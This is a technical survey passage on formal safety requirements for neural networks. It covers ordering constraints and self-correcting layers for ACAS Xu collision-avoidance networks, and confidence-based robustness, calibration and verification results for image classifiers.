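Leino and colleagues define a safe-ordering constraint as a pair $\langle P, Q \rangle$. The precondition $P$ is any condition on the input that a computer can check. The postcondition $Q$ is built from comparisons between two outputs, such as $y_0 < y_1$, joined by "and" and "or". Whenever the input satisfies $P$, the outputs must satisfy $Q$. They assume that no two outputs are equal, so "not $y_0 < y_1$" can be written as $y_1 < y_0$, and $Q$ doesn't need a separate "not".

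With the highest score as the best and "clear of conflict" as output 0, property 3 has the postcondition

$$y_0 < y_1 \;\text{ or }\; y_0 < y_2 \;\text{ or }\; y_0 < y_3 \;\text{ or }\; y_0 < y_4.$$

The rule requires at least one turn to rank above "clear of conflict" but doesn't specify which. The network has to learn that, so it can satisfy the rule and still choose a bad turn. A network that chooses the right turn can also break property 2 by ranking "clear of conflict" last.

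Nine of the ten properties fit this form. Leino and colleagues left out property 1 because it limits a raw score, and they consider raw scores less meaningful than the order of the scores. The form also excludes rules that set a minimum softmax confidence.

### The self-correcting layer

Trying to prove that a network obeys such rules doesn't fix a network that breaks them. Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks each output as the network runs and reorders the scores if they break a rule.

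1. It checks which preconditions are true of the input, and collects the corresponding postconditions. If the outputs already satisfy them, it returns the outputs unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it rewrites the postconditions as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of comparisons that must all hold. It tries the alternatives that allow the network's original top class to stay on top before the others.
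3. It draws each alternative as a graph, with an arrow from the class that must score higher to the one that must score lower. If the arrows form a cycle, the comparisons contradict each other, as when A must beat B, B must beat C and C must beat A. The layer takes the first alternative without a cycle, and returns a special "no answer" output if there isn't one.
4. It sorts the classes into an order that follows all the arrows, with the original top class first if the arrows allow it.
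5. It sorts the network's original scores from highest to lowest and hands them out in that order.

In an example from Leino and colleagues, a network produces the scores [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. If property 2 applies, this output breaks it, because "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The layer can repair the output by putting "clear of conflict" above any one of the turns, and here it picks weak right. This alternative needs only one arrow, so there can't be a cycle.

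Weak left had the highest score and keeps it, so the advisory is still weak left. One order that follows the arrow is weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. Assigning the sorted scores (900, 500, 300, 140 and 100) in this order gives [300, 900, 140, 100, 500], and "clear of conflict" is now third.

The layer guarantees that its output satisfies every rule that applies, unless the rules contradict each other on that input. It also guarantees that the network's top class stays the same whenever at least one permitted order puts that class first. The corrected network is therefore at least as accurate as the original if the rules never forbid the correct answer.

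Leino and colleagues compared their method with ART, which adds a penalty for breaking the rules to the training loss. ART can't guarantee that training will bring this penalty to zero.

| Networks | Measure | Original | ART | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ACAS Xu networks that broke rules | Networks made safe | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| | Accuracy | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 9 ACAS Xu networks that didn't | Accuracy | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
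| Vehicle collision detector | Rules guaranteed, out of 500 | 328 | 481 | 500 |
| | Accuracy | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The table wasn't publicly available, so the accuracy figures for ACAS Xu measure agreement with the original networks, which score 100 percent by definition. None of the 5,000 test points for each network required a change of advisory. The results therefore confirm that the layer keeps the network's advisory when no change is needed, but they don't show whether its corrections lead to good advisories.

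On a graphics processor, the layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu, which made each prediction up to eight times slower. The added time depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network. With 100 image classes, the layer added 0.77 milliseconds to a network with a million parameters and 0.82 to one with 24 million. Julian and colleagues expected the system to run its networks hundreds of times a second when up to 30 intruders are nearby. At 0.26 milliseconds each, 300 corrections would take 0.08 seconds on that processor, but older aircraft computers are much slower.

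### What happens when the system averages

Leino and colleagues say the order of all the advisories matters, not only the top one, and give the averaging of scores over possible states as one reason. But the average depends on the scores' values, and the scores in two states can each satisfy a rule about order while their average violates it.

A constructed example has three advisories: clear of conflict, left and right. The aircraft is in one of two equally likely states, and the sensors can't distinguish them.

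| | Clear of conflict | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| State 2 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Average | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose a rule forbids "clear of conflict" from ranking first, as property 3 does. Both states satisfy the rule, since left is better in one and right in the other, so a self-correcting layer would change nothing. But the average ranks "clear of conflict" first by a wide margin.

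The order of the scores alone can't show this. If the better turn scored 30 instead of 11, every ranking would stay the same, but the averages would be 10 for "clear of conflict" and 15 for each turn, so the system would advise a turn. "Clear of conflict" wins only when the worse turn loses more points than the better turn gains, and in the table the worse turn loses 10 while the better turn gains 1.

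The advisory may be the right one, because if the scores are accurate, doing nothing is better on average than guessing which way to turn. Someone writing a safety rule has to decide whether it applies to each state the aircraft might be in or to the advisory the aircraft receives. A rule that is sensible for a known state may be wrong when the state is uncertain.

Some rules do survive averaging. If strong right scores higher than weak left in every possible state, and no weight is negative, then

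$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,\text{strong right}) > \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,\text{weak left}),$$

because each term on the left is at least as large as the corresponding term on the right, and at least one is larger. The same argument works for any number of comparisons joined by "and". It fails for "or" because different states can satisfy different parts of the rule, as in the example. An "or" rule is safe only if the same part holds in every state.

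Four of the nine order properties pass this test. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 pass because each requires one advisory to beat all the others, which is a list of comparisons joined by "and". Properties 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 fail because each contains an "or". These include properties 3 and 4, which forbid the system from reporting that all is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead. Property 3 would pass if it required one particular turn to beat "clear of conflict", but that turn might be wrong in some of the situations the property covers.

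Even an "and" rule is guaranteed to hold for the average scores only if its precondition is true in every possible state. Property 5 covers intruders between 250 and 400 feet away. If the sensors allow for a distance of 450 feet, the rule doesn't constrain the scores in that state, and those scores could outweigh the rest in the average.

The correction can also change the average. In the example with [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], the layer raises "clear of conflict" from 100 to 300. Suppose that in a second, equally likely state, "clear of conflict" scores 900, weak left 200 and the other turns 0. Before the correction, the averages are 500 for "clear of conflict" and 550 for weak left, so the system advises weak left. Afterwards, "clear of conflict" averages 600 and becomes the advisory. The correction was meant only to keep "clear of conflict" out of last place in the first state, but it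 has cancelled the turn, even though weak left still scores highest in that state. Swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and strong left would also have satisfied the rule, but it would have raised "clear of conflict" only to 140 in the first state and its average only to 520, leaving weak left as the advisory.

One could instead apply the layer after averaging, to the scores that decide the advisory. This would enforce an "or" rule on what the aircraft does, but it would require a way to decide whether the precondition holds when the state is uncertain. It would also sometimes reject the advisory with the best expected result.

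In a second example from Leino and colleagues, their approach works even though the program averages logits. An image classifier has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and the program runs it on several images of the same object. The program considers only the classes that appear among the top five on at least one image, and picks the one with the highest average logit. The rule requires the top five classes on each image to come from the same group. Every class the program considers therefore belongs to the same group as the top class on some image, so whichever class has the highest average does too.

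### Which parts of the values matter

The argument against raw values is right about their absolute level. If we add a constant $c(s)$ to all the scores in state $s$ and multiply every score by the same positive number $k$, the average becomes

$$\sum_s b(s)\bigl[k\,Q(s,a) + c(s)\bigr] = k\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a) + \sum_s b(s)\,c(s).$$

The last sum is the same for every advisory, so the offset in each state doesn't affect the choice, even with averaging. A limit on one raw score, as in property 1, still doesn't determine any advisory.

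The size of the gaps between scores in one state relative to another can decide the outcome. If we multiply the scores of state 1 in the constructed example by 20 and leave state 2 alone, the averages become 105, 110 and 5.5, and left wins. This could matter for the real system because it has 45 networks. If the time until loss of vertical separation is uncertain, the possible states may fall under different networks, and a network whose scores are too large would have too much influence on the averages. Rescaling is harmless only if it affects all the networks equally. With online costs, even equal rescaling can change the outcome, because doubling every score halves the effect of a fixed cost.

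Julian and colleagues describe two ways to combine the scores when there are several intruders. One adds up each advisory's scores over all the intruders, so the choice of advisory again depends on the gaps between scores and isn't affected by an offset added to all of one intruder's scores. The other considers only the worst-case intruder. If the system identifies that intruder by comparing scores, the offsets matter too.

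Verification tools may eventually check rules about averages directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks. The competition introduced a new format for writing rules, which allows arithmetic on the outputs and several uses of the same network in one rule. Both are needed to state that "clear of conflict" must not win the average over, say, five possible states. Such a rule is harder to check because the tool must analyze several copies of the network at once. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove a rule involving two copies only for small networks.

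### Collisions that single-output rules miss

All ten properties concern the output for a single input. In a real encounter, the system gives a series of advisories, and each one changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next input. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions all favour the system.

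They worked backwards from collisions. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such states into 1.27 million small regions. For each region they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. Repeating this step either runs out of positions, which proves that the region can't be reached, or leads back to the start of an encounter. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the inputs before running the networks. They then replayed, without rounding, any collision they found.

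They usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder came up from behind while the ownship was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the ownship back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

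Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the vertical separation was constant, and 0.07 when it was changing. They proved the rounded version of the system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

In these collisions, the networks ranked the wrong advisory first. Averaging over possible states can't explain them, because with perfect sensors there is only one possible state. Rules about order could in principle forbid each error, but someone would have to know in advance where it occurs. The self-correcting layer ensures that the networks obey the nine rules, but obeying them isn't enough to guarantee that the aircraft stay apart.

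### Checking or replacing the networks

More recent work compares the networks with the tables at every point, or does without the networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of the 45 networks against a set of ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where the tables advised a turn. Julian and colleagues reported 90 to 94 percent for turns. The newer figures may understate the networks' accuracy, because the newer tables probably come from a different version of the system. They have nearly 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the table used for training.

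Boniol and colleagues replaced each table with a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state, with identical parts stored only once. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables in every state. Each takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 for a table and about 0.5 for the corresponding networks.

An exact copy also lets researchers check the ten properties against the tables themselves. Properties 5 and 7 each fail in two of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues see a conflict with the earlier proofs and ask whether the tables or the properties should define correct behaviour. The conflict over these two properties is smaller than it looks, because the failures are in tables for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues did not test, and where they did prove property 5, the table satisfies it too. Properties 1 and 2 also fail in three tables,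 but the diagrams store only the final advisory, so they can't be used to check a limit on a score or which advisory ranks last. These two results must concern some other version of the properties.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep the networks and add a small table of the inputs on which they are wrong. The system checks this table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there. They tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. Networks with three to five hidden layers were correct on at least 97 percent of the original table's entries. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Its output is correct at every point of the original table, though not necessarily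 between the points. The full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified ones, so the method may not scale to them.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the decision diagrams can't handle encounters with several intruders, because the system then has to combine the costs of each advisory and the diagrams leave out the scores. The diagrams also can't be used to compute a weighted average over possible states. Both limits bear directly on the case for order. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits per value and make the diagrams much larger.

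## Safety requirements stated as a confidence level

Ordering constraints leave out confidence, but some researchers want safety requirements to mention it, mainly because of a weakness in local robustness, the most common requirement for image classifiers. A network is locally robust at an image $x^*$ if no small change to the image changes the predicted class:

$$\lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x^*).$$

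The distance is often the largest change to any one pixel value. With $\epsilon = 16/255$, for example, each value can change by up to 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A search can miss a misclassified image within this distance, so researchers use verification tools to look for proofs that none exists, as Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu.

### Relaxed, strong and top-k robustness

Local robustness counts every misclassification as a failure, however unsure the network is. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a CIFAR-10 network. The network correctly classified a photograph of a horse with 85.6 percent confidence. After a change of at most 16/255 per pixel value, it classified the image as a deer with 24.1 percent confidence, while "horse" still had 20.4 percent. It also correctly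 classified an airplane with 88.9 percent confidence, but after a change within the same limit it classified the image as an automobile with 22.1 percent, while "airplane" had 21.4 percent. A verification tool proved that every misclassified image within this distance of either photograph had a confidence below 80 percent.

Afzal and colleagues therefore define a relaxed requirement that permits such mistakes. They also consider a strong requirement, which forbids large falls in confidence, and top-$k$ robustness, which earlier researchers proposed.

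| Requirement | What must hold for every nearby image | The horse that became a deer |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same class as the original | Fails |
| Relaxed | Same class, or a confidence below $\tau$ | Passes at $\tau$ = 80% |
| Strong | Same class, with a confidence above $\tau_2$, if the original's confidence was at least $\tau_1$ | Fails |
| Top-$k$ | Same set of $k$ highest classes, in any order | Fails for $k$ = 2 |

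The horse image fails the top-2 requirement because its two highest classes were "horse" and "dog" before the change and "deer" and "horse" after it. For a ship image, the network's confidence in "ship" fell from 96.2 to 22.2 percent, but "ship" remained the top class, so this drop violates only the strong robustness requirement.

Top-$k$ robustness uses only the class order. With $k = 2$, it allows a 7 to become a 9 if those digits remain the top two, but it forbids a new runner-up even when the top class stays the same, so it is not simply a weaker form of local robustness. Of 90 tests on handwritten digits, 18 violated local robustness and 21 violated top-2 robustness. A looser version, which accepts a nearby image if either its top class or its top two classes match the original's, had 9 violations.

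### What the verification tools found

Relaxed robustness combines many comparisons with "and" and "or", which most verification tools handle badly. Afzal and colleagues translate the whole rule into a few extra ReLU layers at the end of the network, so the tool has to check only one number. For example, two quantities $a$ and $b$ are both at most zero exactly when $\text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(b) = 0$. This let them use α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). On the digits, α,β-CROWN ran out of time less often than Marabou, another verifier, which was given the same rules directly.

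The reported evaluation covers 8,870 benchmarks on networks with up to 138 million parameters. These benchmarks draw on 458 combinations of a network, an image and a permitted change, so most of the total must come from testing the same combinations under different requirements. The table shows the results for local robustness, and for relaxed robustness as $\tau$ increases.

| Data | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time | Relaxed robustness with a higher $\tau$ |
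|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 63 | 18 | 9 | More proofs |
| CIFAR-10 | 220 | 44 | 41 | More proofs |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 42 | 3 | No change, even at 98% |
| ImageNet | 6 | 1 | 11 | One more proof, from 90% |

The traffic-sign networks made their mistakes with confidence close to 100 percent. One classified an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99 percent confidence after a small change. Afzal and colleagues call this a red flag, because a person who checks only low-confidence predictions would never see such an error.

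### From a confidence level to a logit gap

Verification tools work with linear comparisons, and softmax contains exponentials. The gap $g$ between the top logit and the runner-up solves most of this problem. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by $e^{z_{\text{top}}}$ gives

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}}.$$

The runner-up contributes $e^{-g}$ to the sum, and none of the other classes contributes more than that. With $K$ classes the sum therefore lies between $e^{-g}$ and $(K-1)e^{-g}$, so

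$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-g}} \;\le\; p_{\text{top}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

Solving each side for a confidence level $\tau$ gives two thresholds. A gap above $\log\frac{(K-1)\tau}{1-\tau}$ guarantees a confidence above $\tau$, and a gap below $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ rules it out. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.8$, the thresholds are $\log 36 \approx 3.58$ and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

If the gap between the top two logits falls between the two thresholds, whether the confidence reaches $\tau$ depends on the other logits. At a gap of 2.5, the confidence is 92 percent if the remaining eight classes have much lower logits than the runner-up, but only 57 percent if they all tie with it. With two classes, the thresholds are equal. With 1,000 classes and $\tau = 0.8$, the upper threshold rises to 8.29, while the lower one stays at 1.39.

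To prove relaxed robustness, Afzal and colleagues require every misclassified image to have a gap below the lower threshold. This is safe because such an image must have a confidence below $\tau$, but it is stricter than the actual requirement. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.8$, the tool could report a counterexample with a confidence as low as 31 percent. For strong robustness, they use the upper threshold for the same reason. These rules are ordering constraints with a margin, such as "this logit must exceed that one by 3.58".

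### Passing by dividing the logits

A requirement with a margin depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by the same large number shrinks every gap between them without changing any prediction. Pixel values are bounded, so the gaps have some upper bound $G$. Dividing the logits by anything greater than $G/\log 4$ puts every gap below $\log 4$ and every confidence below 80 percent. The network then satisfies relaxed robustness at 80 percent around every image, although it makes the same mistakes as before.

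The network also satisfies strong robustness if its confidence on the original images falls below $\tau_1$, because the requirement then no longer applies to them. Multiplying the logits can also help it meet the requirement. If the network is locally robust around an image, a large enough multiplier raises its confidence on all nearby images above any $\tau_2$ below 100 percent. Neither operation changes local or top-$k$ robustness.

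The network read the speed-limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99 percent confidence. With the dataset's 43 classes, that confidence corresponds to a gap of about 9 to 13 between the two largest logits. Dividing the logits by just 10 would bring the gap below $\log 4$, so the mistake would no longer count against relaxed robustness at 80 percent, but the network would still misread the sign. The traffic-sign networks also had 100 percent confidence on all the original images, so their near-certain mistakes may partly reflect the scale of their logits.

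The digit networks had the opposite problem. Afzal and colleagues first set $\tau_1$ to 57.5 percent for strong robustness, and every digit image passed trivially because the network's confidence on the original was lower than that. They give confidences for two correctly classified digits, 23.6 and 23.2 percent. Softmax gives 23.2 percent when the output is 1 for one digit and 0 for the other nine, so these networks may have learned to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. If so, an output of 1 already means near certainty, and softmax is the wrong way to convert it to a confidence. As long as such outputs stay between 0 and 1, the gap between any two is at most 1, which is less than $\log 4$ (about 1.39), so relaxed robustness at 80 percent holds automatically.

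### Calibrating first

Fitting a temperature on held-out images before verification would set the scale of the logits, which could otherwise be chosen freely. It would also prevent an accurate network from passing by giving low confidence to every image. If a network is calibrated and right on 95 percent of images, its average confidence is also 95 percent. If its confidence is below 0.8 on a share $s$ of the images, the average is at most $0.8s + (1 - s)$, or $1 - 0.2s$, so $s$ can't exceed a quarter. At least three quarters of ordinary images must therefore have a confidence of 80 percent or more.

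But calibration doesn't limit the confidence of the worst image near a given one. It is an average over images as they normally occur, whereas a robustness requirement covers every image in a region, including ones that only a deliberate search would find. Suppose that next to every test image there is another that the network misclassifies with 99 percent confidence. None of these is in the test set, so they don't affect the ECE. If an attacker selects only misclassified images, the accuracy on them is zero at every confidence level, so a confidence of 80 percent on such an image doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of being right.

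Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that small changes to images can greatly worsen calibration without changing any predicted class. For each image, they searched for a small change that raised the cross-entropy loss but kept the prediction the same, which lowers the confidence of correct predictions. For a ResNet on ImageNet, changes of at most 2/255 raised the calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percent. Accuracy didn't change, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The calibration error of a network trained to resist attacks started higher but rose less, from 9.0 to at most 13.5 percent.

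A relaxed requirement could instead take its threshold from the network's own logit gaps on ordinary images. It could use, for example, the gap that 90 percent of correctly classified test images exceed, and require every misclassified image near $x^*$ to have a smaller gap. Halving all the logits would halve both the gaps and the threshold, so rescaling couldn't help a network pass. This requirement would suit selective prediction, which needs only a ranking of images by gap.

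### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also tried to limit how bad calibration can get under attack. They start from a smoothed classifier, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. For such a classifier, one can often guarantee that the prediction stays the same within some distance, and that its confidence stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. (The guarantees come from random samples, so they hold with high probability.) The worst case for the Brier score of the top class then gives every correct prediction its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest:

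$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right].$$

Suppose ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.9, nine are correct, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.8 and 0.95. The Brier score is 0.09 without an attack and at most about 0.126 with one. The ECE can rise from zero to 0.275 if the nine correct predictions move to 0.8 and the wrong one moves to 0.95 in a separate bin. In larger problems the worst ECE is hard to find because each prediction has to be assigned to a bin. Emde and colleagues solve this problem only approximately, so their worst ECE is an estimate, not a proven limit.

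These limits apply to the average error when an attacker changes every image in a set without changing any prediction. They do not cover the image whose prediction changed from horse to deer, although relaxed robustness was designed for such cases.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that works on an existing network without smoothing. For each confidence bin, it sets an upper limit on the difference between accuracy and average confidence under attack. The limit is the sum of three terms: the difference measured on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and $L \times R$, where $R$ is the size of the permitted change and $L$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin. On eight kinds of medical image, the measured difference stayed within the limit in 90 to 99 percent of bins for vision transformers, compared with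 less than half for simpler methods. The method did worse on three datasets whose test images differed from the earlier ones.

The limits were also loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They are not proven either, because Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope only at the original image, and the confidence may change faster a short distance away. Fillioux and colleagues also treat the change in accuracy under attack as sampling error, although an attack can change the predictions themselves.

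### A requirement for every pair of inputs

Local robustness and its variants cover the surroundings of one chosen image. Extending local robustness to all possible inputs would make it impossible to satisfy for any useful classifier of continuous data, since two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be as close together as one likes. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by exempting unsure predictions. For every pair of sufficiently similar inputs $x$ and $x'$, they require

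$$\text{confidence}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x').$$

A boundary can then exist wherever the network is unsure. At $\kappa = 0.8$, the horse and the deer violate this rule because the network had 85.6 percent confidence in the horse. Relaxed robustness, by contrast, depends only on the confidence of the misclassified image. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) distinguishes an asymmetric property, like that of Athavale and colleagues, from a symmetric one that applies only when both inputs exceed the confidence level.

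Athavale and colleagues verified small networks, with up to 50 neurons, by joining two copies of each and using the same limits on softmax as above. A credit-risk network was robust at confidences above 75 percent. They tested fairness by comparing people who differed in a sensitive attribute but were otherwise alike. For a network that predicted reoffending, they proved that ethnicity couldn't change a prediction with more than 99.9 percent confidence, but found a case where it changed one with 96.9 percent. The method suits only networks with few classes, because the upper and lower limits on softmax can differ by up to 0.17 with three classes and 0.5 with ten. With ten classes, a gap of $\log 3$ between the two largest logits is compatible with any confidence from 25 to 75 percent.

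Rescaling affects these results as well. The credit network has two classes, so a confidence of 75 percent corresponds to a logit gap of $\log 3$. Halving its logits would lower the proven threshold to 63 percent without changing any credit decision. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that an unsure network can satisfy their property vacuously, and treat calibration as a separate problem. But we can use their thresholds to compare the robustness of two networks only if a given confidence means the same thing in both.

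Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, guard against the vacuous case by checking that at least one input exceeds the threshold. This check is weak because a single unusual input can satisfy it. Their networks consist of logic gates that vote for classes, and the confidence is the winning class's share of all votes. Multiplying every class's vote count by the same number doesn't change this share, but adding the same number to each count does. With 8 votes against 2, the confidence is 80 percent. Adding ten gates per class that always vote yes would make it 18 against 12, or 60 percent, with the same winner.

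### Comparing concepts by order alone

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, also use order, but they compare human concepts instead of classes. Their language, Con_spec, can express the rule that whenever a network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger in the image than "ears". They measure strength with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. A concept's strength is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the average vector of captions describing the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object". To apply this measure to a separate image classifier, they first fit a linear map from the classifier's internal features to CLIP's space.

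The length of the image's vector appears on both sides of a cosine comparison, so it cancels and can't affect the outcome. This leaves a linear rule that a solver can check in seconds. But the order still depends on the concepts having comparable baselines. A concept that scores high on every image will be ranked too high in some comparisons, just as a language model's preference for the letter A can put the wrong answer first. In tests on trucks, most of the expected comparisons usually held, but those involving the concept "text" were less reliable. Even when an image has neither wheels nor ears, one concept has to rank above the other, because the specification language can't express that a concept is absent.

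Mangal and colleagues checked rules of this kind for a ResNet that was 96.7 percent accurate on ten classes. They searched regions of its internal features rather than pixels, and found that the rules held only in small regions. They found no violation of any rule in two of the eleven smallest regions for trucks, but each of those two regions contained only one valid input.
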